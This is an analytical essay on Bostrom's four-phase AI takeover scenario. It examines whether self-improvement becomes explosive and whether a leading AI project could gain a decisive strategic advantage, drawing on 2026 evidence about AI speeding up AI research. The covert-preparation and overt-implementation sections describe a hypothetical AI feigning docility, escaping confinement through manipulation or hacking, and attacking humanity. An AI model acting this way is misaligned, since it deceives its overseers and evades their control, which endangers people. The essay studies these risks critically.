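# Bostrom's four-phase AI takeover scenario and the decisive strategic advantage

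## The scenario, its four phases and its premises

The four-phase takeover scenario is a thought experiment about how an artificial intelligence (AI) that begins as software could end up in control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, set it out in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves. The book became a bestseller and did much to introduce a general audience to the idea of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

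Bostrom opens the chapter, on page 91, by asking whether a digital superintelligence that for some reason wanted to take control of the world could do so. He writes in the preface that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near. He thinks such a machine could take control, and he reasons from the human case. People dominate the Earth, he argues, because their brains have a slightly larger set of faculties than those of other animals, which lets them pass on knowledge and build on it from one generation to the next. Something well above the human level could accumulate knowledge and invent technology much faster, and could also plan better. The scenario develops this general claim in more detail.

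### The basic terms

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest (p. 22 of the book). A chess program does not qualify, because it excels in only one domain. The definition does not specify how the intellect works or whether it is conscious. The scenario begins with a seed AI, a much less capable early system that can improve its own intelligence, at first with a great deal of human help.

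The takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by length. A fast one takes days or weeks at most, a medium one months to years, and a slow one decades or longer. (His upper limit for a fast takeoff varies, from days on page 64 of the book to weeks on page 78.) Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later used "slow takeoff" to mean that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Bostrom would call many of the takeoffs that fit this definition medium.

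The speed of a takeoff depends on optimization power and recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that people, or the system itself, put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. At some point in a takeoff, the system may begin to do most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom calls this point the crossover.

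A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, though whoever holds it might never use it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level, which could be a government, an AI or a set of enforced norms. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this agency by two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of the world under it. In the takeover scenario, an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to become the singleton.

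### The six superpowers

It would be convenient to describe a superintelligence with a single number, but Bostrom thinks that no familiar scale would help. On page 93 he imagines learning that some future AI has an IQ of 6,455. Nobody would know what such a machine could actually do, since the score might come from a bundle of special tricks for passing intelligence tests. He therefore works from the other end. He picks six tasks that matter for gaining power and asks whether a system has the skills to excel at them. A system that excels enough at one of these tasks has the corresponding cognitive superpower. His list, on page 94, comes to this:

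| Superpower | Skills involved | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving cognition | Raising the system's own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals and overcoming intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, persuasion, rhetoric | Winning human help, talking its way out of confinement, swaying states and organisations |
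| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Taking computing power, money or infrastructure; breaking out of confinement |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies | Military force, surveillance, space colonization |
| Economic productivity | Skilled intellectual work of many kinds | Earning money to buy influence, services and hardware |

A full superintelligence would have all six superpowers. An AI on its way there might have only some, and much of the scenario depends on how one superpower can produce the rest. Intelligence amplification is the most direct route, because a system that is very good at improving minds can give itself whatever skills it lacks. Bostrom therefore argues that a seed AI whose one great talent is AI research can use it to acquire social skill later, even though it might well start out matching the common picture of a clever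 machine as good at mathematics and hopeless with people. Strategizing is a less direct route, in which the system makes a plan that ends in greater intelligence, for instance by arranging to become the project that human AI researchers most want to work on.

He is less sure whether a system could hold one superpower for long while lacking the others. A very large collection of human-like digital minds might be enormously productive economically and still plan poorly. An AI built only for engineering might excel at technology research, although he suspects that real engineering requires broad abilities, such as working out what the client means and coping when a design goes wrong.

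Bostrom explains how good a system must be to count as "super" only on page 104, at the end of the chapter, and the standard is relative to everybody else. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, the system's ability must substantially exceed that of the rest of global civilization combined. A specialised AI that earned its owners several billion dollars a year would not have the economic productivity superpower, according to an endnote, because the rest of the world economy would still be some ten thousand times larger. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, the system's skill need only be high compared with that of the agents it is up against, such as strategic rivals, the people it wants to influence or computer security experts.

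Readers often miss the difference. Katja Grace's summary of the chapter for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 8*, applies the "rest of civilization combined" test to all six superpowers. Bostrom blurs the difference too when he concludes that at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. That follows where the test is against the rest of the world combined. It does not obviously follow for hacking, where two AIs could each outclass every human defender. In another endnote, he allows that two AIs can sometimes be said to have the same superpower, relative to a field that excludes the other AI. The difference matters when comparing the list with real systems, because beating the defenders of a particular network is far easier than outproducing the world economy.

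### The four phases

The scenario takes up pages 95 to 97. Bostrom begins with a superintelligence that wants power in a world where it has no peers yet, then goes back to show how this situation might have come about.

In the pre-criticality phase, no AI has a superpower. Scientists do ordinary research in AI and related fields, which leads to a seed AI. Its programmers guide its development and do most of the work at first, but the system does more as it becomes more capable. The phase ends when the seed AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are.

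Recursive self-improvement comes next. The AI is now improving its own ability to improve itself, so each gain makes the next one easier, and the result is what Bostrom calls an intelligence explosion. During this phase the AI develops the intelligence amplification superpower and uses it to acquire the other five. By the end it is strongly superintelligent, which the book defines as vastly more capable than all of present-day humanity together. Bostrom equates this phase with the part of the takeoff just after the crossover, provided the gain is explosive and driven by the AI's own efforts. The two don't quite match, because an AI could be a better designer than its own programmers and still contribute less to its progress than they and the rest of the world's researchers do together. It would then have left the first phase without having reached the crossover.

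The third phase is covert preparation. The AI uses its strategizing superpower to draw up a robust plan for achieving its long-term goals. Bostrom stipulates that the plan must not be so stupid that present-day humans can foresee how it would fail, but this condition does not show that a good plan exists. While it prepares, the AI may hide its intelligence and act cooperative and docile to avoid alarming its programmers. If they have confined it to an isolated computer, it may persuade them to give it a connection (social manipulation) or break out through a security flaw (hacking). Once on the internet, it can gather more hardware and knowledge. It can also earn or steal money, though Bostrom's diagram of the phases puts economic productivity in brackets, which fits its supporting role in the scenario. To act in the physical world, the AI could take over robots and automated laboratories,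 recruit human helpers, or pay for what it needs. Technology research continues in the background. The phase lasts until the AI is strong enough to no longer need secrecy.

In the overt implementation phase, the AI pursues its goals openly and at full scale. It might start with a strike, using an advanced weapon it has secretly developed and put in place to wipe out humanity and any automatic systems that could resist. Bostrom also mentions other routes, such as hijacking political processes, manipulating financial markets and seizing existing weapons, although he thinks these might be needlessly slow. If the AI is sure that nobody can interfere, it may not need to attack at all, and people could die because its construction projects destroy their environment. Bostrom gives the phase no end point, and the diagram ends with open-ended construction and expansion.

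Box 6, on pages 98 and 99, adds a more specific story from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). In it, an AI with internet access first becomes able to act in the physical world by using mail-order laboratory services and an unwitting human helper. Bostrom stresses how little of this requires superhuman ability. The scientific design work does, but the planning and persuasion do not, and a human thought up the whole scheme. He concludes that a superintelligence's power lies in its brain and that one compliant human helper would probably be enough to get it through the covert phase.

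### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom does not offer the scenario as a forecast, and on page 97 he warns the reader against fixating on its concrete details, which are unknowable and "intended for illustration only". A superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could. A concrete scenario can therefore at best give a lower bound, as he puts it on page 99, on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could achieve its goals. He also writes in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

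The words "at best" matter because a story sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do only if every step is possible in practice. If the story would work, a superintelligence could do at least that well, and perhaps much better. Showing that one particular weapon could not be built therefore does not refute Bostrom's general claim, but the vividness of a story is not a reason to believe it either. That claim, also on page 99, is that a superintelligence would likely rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its own goals if it has no intellectual peers and people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance.

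### The five premises

Without its illustrations, the scenario needs five things to be true:

1. Self-improvement becomes explosive. Once the AI does most of the work on itself, its ability shoots up, where it might have levelled off or crept upwards over decades.
2. The first superintelligence has no peer. No other AI, and no alliance of people and machines, is close enough behind to hold it in check.
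3. Cognitive ability converts into power over the world. Being much better at thinking is enough to get control of money, machines, territory and people.
4. Preparation can stay hidden long enough. Nobody who could still stop the AI finds out in time.
5. The AI wants control, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Other readers have divided the argument more coarsely. Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, maps the logic of the whole book and draws a single premise from chapter 6. This premise, which he labels "Superpower", is that a superintelligent machine, even in its seed form, is clever enough and has enough physical reach to take control of whatever it could use on Earth, including people. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* reconstructs the book similarly, with the premise that some superintelligent agent is likely to acquire a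 decisive strategic advantage. Both are fair summaries, but people reject such broad premises for quite different reasons. One person may grant that a lone superintelligence would defeat humanity but doubt that it would ever be alone, while another may accept its huge lead in intelligence but doubt that this would give it that much power.

The five premises are also not independent. If self-improvement is explosive and the takeoff lasts only days, a second project is unlikely to be taking off at the same time, and people have little time to notice that something is wrong. Over decades, several projects could rise together and news of them would spread. A fast takeoff therefore makes both the lack of a peer and secrecy more likely, which is why Bostrom writes on page 104 that the speed of the takeoff matters mainly for its effect on the outcome. Because of this dependence, estimating a probability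 for each premise separately and multiplying the five will probably give too low a figure. Evidence against explosive self-improvement likewise counts against more than one premise.

Bostrom treats the AI's motive separately, assuming it in chapter 6 and arguing for it in chapter 7. On page 95 he sets aside how an AI would come to want power, and he ends chapter 6 by noting that "could" is different from "would". His argument in chapter 7 rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis (p. 107) holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not care about human beings. The instrumental convergence thesis (p. 109) holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival, better technology and more resources, because these are useful for almost any final goal.

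On pages 115 and 116, Bostrom combines the two theses with the decisive strategic advantage. His example is a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi. It has no malice, but with more matter and energy it could calculate more digits, and people use up resources and might try to switch it off. It would therefore have a reason to want control even if nobody had built in a desire for power.

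This shows how an AI could come to want control, but not that one will. Orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and has no bearing on which ones AI developers will produce. Instrumental convergence is a claim about tendencies, and Bostrom qualifies it. On page 114 he notes that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to seek more resources, and that an agent unsure whether it has rivals faces strategic considerations that nobody yet fully understands. The motive he describes is clearest in an AI that already has no rivals of similar power.

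## Does self-improvement become explosive?

The first premise is that self-improvement becomes explosive after the crossover. Bostrom argues for it with a simple equation, and most of the disagreement is about one term in that equation.

### The growth equation

On pages 75 to 77 of the book, Bostrom writes the rate at which intelligence changes over time as

dI/dt = O / R

where I is intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. O adds together the efforts of the AI itself, its project and the rest of the world. The crossover comes when the AI's own share exceeds everybody else's.

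In the simpler of Bostrom's two cases, recalcitrance stays at a fixed value k, and the AI spends all its intelligence on improving itself, so O equals I. Then dI/dt = I/k, and the solution is exponential growth: I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level. Each doubling takes the same time, about 0.69k. This growth need not be dramatic, since the world economy also grows exponentially. Its speed depends on k. On page 74, Bostrom suggests that a doubling could take seconds if the gains come from software, and would take longer if they require new computers or factories.

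In the other case, recalcitrance falls as the AI improves. Bostrom starts with a period in which people supply a roughly constant effort, c, and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, about the historical pace of hardware and software combined. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance shrinks as 1/I, which gives dI/dt = c/(1/I) = cI. He supposes that this pattern continues past the crossover, where he adds the AI's own effort to the human effort:

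dI/dt = (c + I)I

At the crossover I equals c, so total effort has just doubled. If t counts the months from then on, the solution is

I / (c + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

The right-hand side reaches 1 at t = 18, which no finite value of I can match. The model therefore has a mathematical singularity at 18 months, where intelligence becomes infinite. Each doubling before then is faster than the last, with the first three taking 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7 months. Capacity has grown a thousandfold by about 17.97 months (Bostrom prints 17.9), less than a day before the singularity. Bostrom adds that the assumptions would fail before the singularity, as the system approached the physical limits of information processing.

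The dramatic result in this second case depends on assuming that human effort stayed constant while capacity doubled every 18 months. If effort was growing, recalcitrance fell more slowly than 1/I, and it may not have fallen at all. Bostrom offers both cases as illustrations and concedes on page 77 that nobody has yet characterized the recalcitrance curve well in the region that matters. He concludes that a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, but he does not rule out a slow one.

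### What if recalcitrance rises?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, keeps the equation and lets recalcitrance grow with intelligence. The easiest improvements come first, he argues, and each later one may take more searching. His model is

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (pI + q)

Here aI is the AI's own effort and b is outside help. Recalcitrance starts at q and rises with intelligence at rate p. As I becomes large, b and q become negligible and the speed of improvement approaches a/p. Intelligence then grows linearly, even though the AI puts all its growing ability into improving itself.

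The table compares three AIs that start at I = 1 with the same initial speed and no outside help. Only recalcitrance differs, and the time units are arbitrary.

| Recalcitrance | I at t = 0.9 | I at t = 5 | I at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 10 | Infinite since t = 1 | Infinite since t = 1 |
| Stays at 1 | 2.5 | 148 | 22,026 |
| Rises as (I + 1)/2 | 2.1 | 8.8 | 18.1 |

The last two rows are still close at t = 0.9, though only one leads to an explosion. Early measurements of a real takeoff might make it just as hard to tell which kind is under way. Growth can also fall between the cases in the table. If recalcitrance rises only as the square root of I, growth keeps accelerating but never becomes exponential.

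Bostrom does discuss the possibility of rising recalcitrance, although Benthall claims that he never mentions it. On page 69 Bostrom describes how it might rise again for emulated brains once people have made the obvious improvements, and on page 73 he says that a fast takeoff could happen despite a moderate rise if optimization power grows quickly enough. Benthall's complaint that the book gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance is more justified, but it also applies to his own straight line, because progress that looks linear on one scale can look exponential on another.

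Benthall's second argument is that an AI cannot do much to improve its own powers of prediction, which any kind of intelligence needs. He treats prediction as Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner starts with prior probabilities for various hypotheses and updates them on data. He considers four ways an AI might do this better. It can calculate the update more accurately, until the calculation is exact, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently choose a better prior, because a prior is by definition whatever bias did not come from data. It can gather better data, but only by interacting with the world.

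These limits are real, but the argument does not show that any AI is near them, and an AI far from perfect accuracy could still improve enormously. The point about priors is also weaker than it sounds, since AI researchers regularly try different designs and keep those that learn best, and an AI could do the same. Above all, Bostrom counts hardware and knowledge as sources of improvement, along with the AI rewriting its own code. Benthall accepts that better hardware and more knowledge would help, and that his argument is not decisive. His argument does show that an AI may have to wait for chips and experiments, however clever it becomes.

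One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance is weaker now than it was in 2014. On page 71 he imagines a machine that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed, and masters the Library of Congress within weeks. He says an AI could get this boost if it reached human level before absorbing such material. Today's language models learn from much of the internet at the start of their training, so they have already gained most of this boost.

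### Will weaker systems change the world first?

Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, but he argued in 2018 that slightly weaker AI would transform the world before the explosion began. A worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, he reasoned, and a slightly worse version of a powerful AI would have almost as much impact, so the worse version should come first. He thinks most of the history of technology fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

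His "slow takeoff" would still be fast. World output would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, compared with roughly 3% now. A doubling within a single year could follow soon afterwards, so the whole process might take a few years, whereas Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades.

Christiano has a similar answer to the idea that self-improvement would produce a sudden jump. He argues that before an AI improves itself quickly, a worse one will improve itself slowly, and people will see its effects.

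Yudkowsky expects a more abrupt change. In a passage Bostrom quotes on page 70, Yudkowsky argues that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they focus on differences among humans. The gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, though it seems huge to us. An AI could spend years below the human range, where its progress would look like different grades of stupidity, and then cross the whole range in a month or so. The comparison with chimpanzees also suggests that a modest change in a mind can make an enormous difference to what it achieves.

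Christiano regards this comparison as the best argument for a fast takeoff, but a weak one. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas AI developers try to make every version useful, so chimpanzees are a poor guide to what a slightly weaker AI could do. Evidence from 2026 models supports him. The research group Epoch AI gave them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two scored 65% on average when judged by the standards Epoch expects of human work. These models are already useful, though they can't yet replace the staff.

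Yudkowsky made another reply in a 2021 debate with Christiano. He argued that useful systems may still have little effect on total output, because regulation and other obstacles can keep them out of much of the economy until far more powerful systems arrive. If so, there would be little warning of those systems in economic growth.

### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

The best evidence on premise 1 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines whether AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

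METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

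Outsiders cannot check all of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions matter especially for the recalcitrance curve. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks was redacted.

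A doubled pace of progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training, so if algorithms account for the whole speed-up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour when computing power for experiments is held fixed. Researchers would then have to get through four to nine times as much work. She raises this to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

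The last step in Cotra's argument involves the rising recalcitrance that Benthall describes. Before AI helped much, she writes, growth in staff and computing power made up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. That growth also makes Bostrom's assumption of constant human effort doubtful. The human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so the help from AI must keep growing for progress to stay at twice its former pace, and must grow even faster for progress to accelerate again. Cotra thinks AI's help could grow that fast, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

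AI has done less well when it has to do the research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered a single research problem, and the models were weaker than the ones Anthropic was using internally by October. Even so, the result suggests that AI can greatly speed up a project that people direct before it can direct one itself.

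METR has found a similar pattern in publicly available models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In METR's original plot, time horizons doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and finds some abilities still growing exponentially. Models do less well on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to the same article. Choosing what to study is a large part of research, and it is harder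 to train models to do this because success is hard to check automatically.

### Where this leaves the first two phases

There is now evidence for much of the pre-criticality phase. AI already does a large share of the work on its successors, which Bostrom treats as equivalent to improving itself. But the phase ends when AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, and the Epoch test suggests that the models it covered had not yet reached that point.

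It is harder to say whether the crossover has happened. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's estimates that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In Bostrom's second case, growth at the crossover is twice as fast as people alone could make it, so a factor of 1.7 would put AI a little short of the crossover. If Cotra is right that researchers get ten times as much done with AI, then AI already accounts for most of the effective labour. But that labour still depends on human direction, and it is unclear how to divide the credit between a researcher and a tool when neither would get far alone.

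The explosion itself remains an extrapolation. A single rise in the pace of progress, to about double, could be the start of a curve that keeps steepening or a one-time gain that rising recalcitrance later wears away. Settling the question would require seeing the pace keep rising without a matching increase in computing power or staff. Lifland and colleagues, forecasters whose group wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expect to see this soon. They think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their forecast is informed, but it depends heavily on METR's estimate and on a model of how the speed-up will compound.

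The economic sign Christiano predicted, a doubling of world output in four years, has not appeared. Output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year this would require, and Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its successes on benchmarks. Christiano was right that weaker systems would come first and would gradually speed up research, but so far they have changed AI research much more than the wider economy. If the forecasts for 2027 are right and output then soars, there will have been no time for a four-year doubling first, and the explosion will have begun in an economy much like the one Yudkowsky expected.

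## When does a lead become a decisive strategic advantage?

The second premise is that the first superintelligence has no peer. If several systems went through takeoff together, even an explosive one would not put a single AI in charge of the world. Whether the premise is true depends on how far apart the leading projects are and how large a lead must be before nobody can catch up or resist.

### What counts as decisive

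Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination (p. 78). A project could have this advantage without using it, and an attempt to use it could still fail through bad luck. Countries could also create a singleton without any one project winning, by agreeing on global norms and enforcing them.

How much capability an AI needs for a decisive strategic advantage depends on how capable everyone else is. A machine that could have taken over the world of 2014 might fail in a world full of slightly weaker machines. Wu (2022) adds, in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that rivals need only enough power to block the leader, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to dominate.

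Chapter 5 of the book is about projects getting ahead of other projects, whereas the takeover scenario in chapter 6 is about an AI. A company whose AI is far better than any other has an advantage over its competitors, but it may still be able to switch the AI off. To take over, the AI needs an advantage over everybody, including the company. The company's lead makes this easier because an AI that escapes the company's control will meet no comparable AI, but the lead does not by itself weaken that control.

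### Bostrom's argument from gaps

A leader's discoveries tend to spread, which helps the projects behind it. On page 79, Bostrom compares these projects to cyclists sheltered by the rider in front. Just as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter, a project that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to copy them. Bostrom adds that an AI could keep secrets better than a human organisation, since its parts would be perfectly loyal and rivals could not bribe them. But this helps only once the AI runs the project, because until then the secrets are held by people who can talk or change jobs.

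To estimate how large the gaps might be, Bostrom looks at six technology races of the twentieth century. The dates and approximate gaps on pages 80 and 81 are these:

| Technology | Leader | Next | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
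| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

(The 36 months for the fusion bomb fit the first Soviet test of a two-stage weapon, in 1955, better than the 1953 date in the table.)

Bostrom observes that these gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. A medium takeoff is therefore the uncertain case, in which he thinks two projects might well overlap or might well not.

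These six cases do little to narrow down what to expect in a medium takeoff, because there are so few of them and half have gaps of four months or less. They also record only when each country first did something, and a first bomb is much less than an arsenal. Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison, since they need no new factories. British government cryptographers had the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics rediscovered them in 1976 and 1978, and outsiders did not know about this lead.

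### What a six-month lead is worth

Two takeoffs can overlap and still leave one project far ahead. In Bostrom's example on page 82, a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months from the human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months before the follower. When the leader finishes in month 12, the follower still depends mainly on human researchers, because it reaches its crossover only in month 15. Bostrom thinks the leader could then disable its competitors and make its lead permanent.

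If the lead is only two months, the follower reaches its crossover in month 11. When the leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, the follower's AI has been driving its own improvement for a month and needs only two more to catch up. The two cases differ in whether the lead is longer than the three months from crossover to superintelligence. The time it takes to reach the crossover, here nine months, makes no difference.

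A short lead could still be decisive if growth keeps accelerating. In Bostrom's model of falling recalcitrance, when the leader has grown a thousandfold, a follower two months behind has grown only about twelvefold since its crossover, so the leader is about 80 times as capable. If capacity instead doubled every three months, the same two months would make the leader only 1.6 times as capable, which might not be enough to overcome a determined rival. Premise 2 therefore depends on the shape of the growth curve as well as the size of the lead.

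The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. A follower that stole the leader's finished model could close the gap at once.

### Can one project outpace the world?

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2014 that no small project could get so far ahead. He sees intelligence as an average over many mental skills, which depend on many well-made parts, or modules. To become much better at everything, a project would need thousands of better modules, while the rest of the world, with far more people, worked on the same problem. If the project kept its discoveries secret, it would lose the income from selling them. Hanson compares Bostrom's picture to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and imagines one blacksmith creating it alone.

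Some of this has aged badly. Hanson expected software to take perhaps centuries to rival human abilities, but twelve years later, Epoch's tests show that models already do useful professional work. Developers have also found a way to improve many skills at once, since more data and computing power steadily improve a model's performance (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The leading projects are no longer small, either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares them to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and notes that some of the world's most powerful corporations are paying for them. Bostrom also uses the Manhattan Project as his example of a project with more relevant ability than the rest of the world combined (p. 75).

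However, Hanson's main point does not depend on his timetable. If better AI speeds up research everywhere, no single project gains an edge. Today's developers are very large, but there are several of them, and one would still have to get far ahead of the others to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), later a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project could win without producing more innovations than the rest of the world. He imagines projects that can all use public discoveries but can keep their own private. The project with the most private discoveries can then use more discoveries than any other, even if the others together discover far more.

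He accepts for the sake of argument Christiano's expectation that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster. During the industrial era, he argues, a country 30 years ahead of the rest could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guesses that Germany as it was in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. A lead of 3 years should therefore be enough if everything happens ten times faster, and about 4 months if it happens a hundred times faster. He thinks leads of a year or so are normal in technology. He put the chance that some project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff at 30% or more.

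No country managed this during the Industrial Revolution, although Britain tried to stop its inventions from leaving the country. Kokotajlo's explanation is that a whole economy leaks much more information than a single AI project, and that spying would not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo also thought the other projects would find it hard to unite against the leader, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face, and a successful alliance would in effect be another project that might win.

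He later withdrew a key step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose that projects gain 100 ideas a year and that the leader has 300 more than the next project. It is three years ahead. If everyone then starts to innovate ten times faster, the other project can cover the same distance in 0.3 years:

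| | Ideas gained per year | Lead in ideas | Lead in years | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 100 | 300 | 3 | 30 years |
| After the speed-up | 1,000 | 300 | 0.3 | 3 years |

The lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage and the project's actual lead have both fallen to a tenth of what they were, so the project is as far from that advantage as before. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 private ideas, which Kokotajlo considers almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

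The result depends on how much the leader discovers for itself. If every project keeps everything secret and relies on its own work, the lead in time does not shrink. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, those ideas help both projects equally, like a strong wind pushing both cars. In the example above, such a leader would add at most 300 private ideas in three years at the new pace, and would then be 0.6 years ahead.

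This leaves two exceptions. Kokotajlo thinks a company that did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain the advantage, though the 30% figure is a guess. By the same simple calculation, such a company would lead by only 1.2 years after three years, but the calculation leaves out that a project with more ideas also finds new ones faster. His other exception is a company that is taken over by its own AIs and then gains control of a state, for instance by lobbying with the help of advanced AI. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could.

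Secrecy therefore matters a great deal to premise 2, and Anthropic's redactions in METR's report are one sign that developers don't share everything. Kokotajlo has since helped to write *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a plan for removing this kind of lead. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

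### The gaps in 2026

The best-measured gap today is between the leading proprietary models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a public proprietary model first reached its score on an index of many benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. The lag depends on how long ago the open model was released. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier.

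Some other measures give larger gaps. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cyber skills, which matter more for a takeover than most benchmark tasks. Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months where the test data are private, compared with 4 to 6 months where they are public.

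By Raschka's measure, at least one other developer is no more than about three months behind the public leader. In Bostrom's example, going from crossover to superintelligence takes the same amount of time, so a rival three months behind would reach crossover just as the leader reached superintelligence. The real lead could be longer because, as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If progress now speeds up for everyone, Kokotajlo's corrected model implies that the time gap will shrink unless the leaders rely mostly on discoveries they keep secret.

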